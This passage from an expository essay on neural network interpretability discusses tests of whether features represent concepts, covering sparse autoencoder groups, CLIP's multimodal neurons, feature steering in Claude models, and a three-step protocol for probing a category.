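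A triangle alone is weak evidence that the model represents a mixture, because three unrelated entries that are active in different contexts would also produce a triangle. Levinson therefore tested whether an activation's position in the shape predicts the next token's probabilities better than the best single entry. Five of the 13 groups passed, three near the corners and four in the interior, with some passing in both. None of the three control groups of randomly chosen entries passed according to the reported values, although a table caption refers to one that did.

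Levinson also moved activations towards a chosen corner and had another model judge whether the resulting text matched that corner's description. The best group scored 0.419, and the control groups scored up to 0.358. The best group seems to represent grammatical person. It had passed the prediction test near the corners but failed it in the interior, where a real mixture should matter most. The four groups that passed in the interior were not in the steering comparison, because their corners could not be described reliably enough. No group has yet passed both the steering test and the more informative interior prediction test, so he rightly calls his evidence preliminary.

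Hedging could make this search harder. If the dictionary has mixed correlated features into one another's decoder directions, some groups may reflect the dictionary's errors more than the model's representations.

### One concept across images and languages

A feature that responds to the same concept in very different forms is less likely to depend on one surface cue. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Cammarata and colleagues described such units in CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. One responded to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and drawings of Spider-Man.

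The same study shows why this isn't enough. Even if a network responds to a concept in both visual and written form, the written cue can override the visual one when they conflict. CLIP identified a picture of a green apple as a Granny Smith with a probability of 85.6%, but when a handwritten label reading "iPod" was stuck to the apple, it assigned "iPod" a probability of 99.7%.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million entries on Claude 3 Sonnet. One entry was active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for pictures of it, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. When the researchers fixed the entry's activation at ten times its normal maximum, the model claimed to be the bridge. This establishes a causal effect, but at a strength that never occurs in ordinary use. Even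 this dictionary was incomplete. The model could name every London borough, but the researchers found entries for only about 60% of them, and missing entries lead to hedging.

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues ran a more specific test on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found that many of the same features were active in all three languages. Replacing the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" made the model give a word similar to "small" in each language. Replacing the features for "small" with features for "hot" made it give the word for "cold". The three prompts share almost no words, so a surface cue can hardly explain these results. Each replacement also changed only the relation or the starting word, and the answer stayed in the same language. English still had a special role, because the shared features had stronger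 direct connections to English output words.

### A protocol for a single category

A researcher who wants to know whether a network represents "blegg" could check the three requirements as follows:

1. Leave some combinations, such as furred purple eggs under the blue lamp, out of the probe's training data, and out of the network's too if possible. Test the probe on them without adjusting its threshold.
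2. Randomize each known cue in turn and report accuracy separately for the objects on which that cue conflicts with the category. With a sparse autoencoder, also look for bleggs that the probe finds but the supposed "blegg" entry misses.
3. Estimate the category's direction from bleggs and rubes that match on everything else known to go with the category. Move the activations along it, within their normal range, and check whether the predicted metal, glow and texture all change by the amounts the category implies while the network's estimate of the lamp stays the same. Repeat this with random directions and with the lamp's direction.

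If the network passes the first two checks but fails the third, it probably represents the category but answers using either something else or a copy of the category that the intervention missed. If moving along the direction changes the answers but the probe fails when cues conflict, the direction probably represents a correlated feature that the network relies on.
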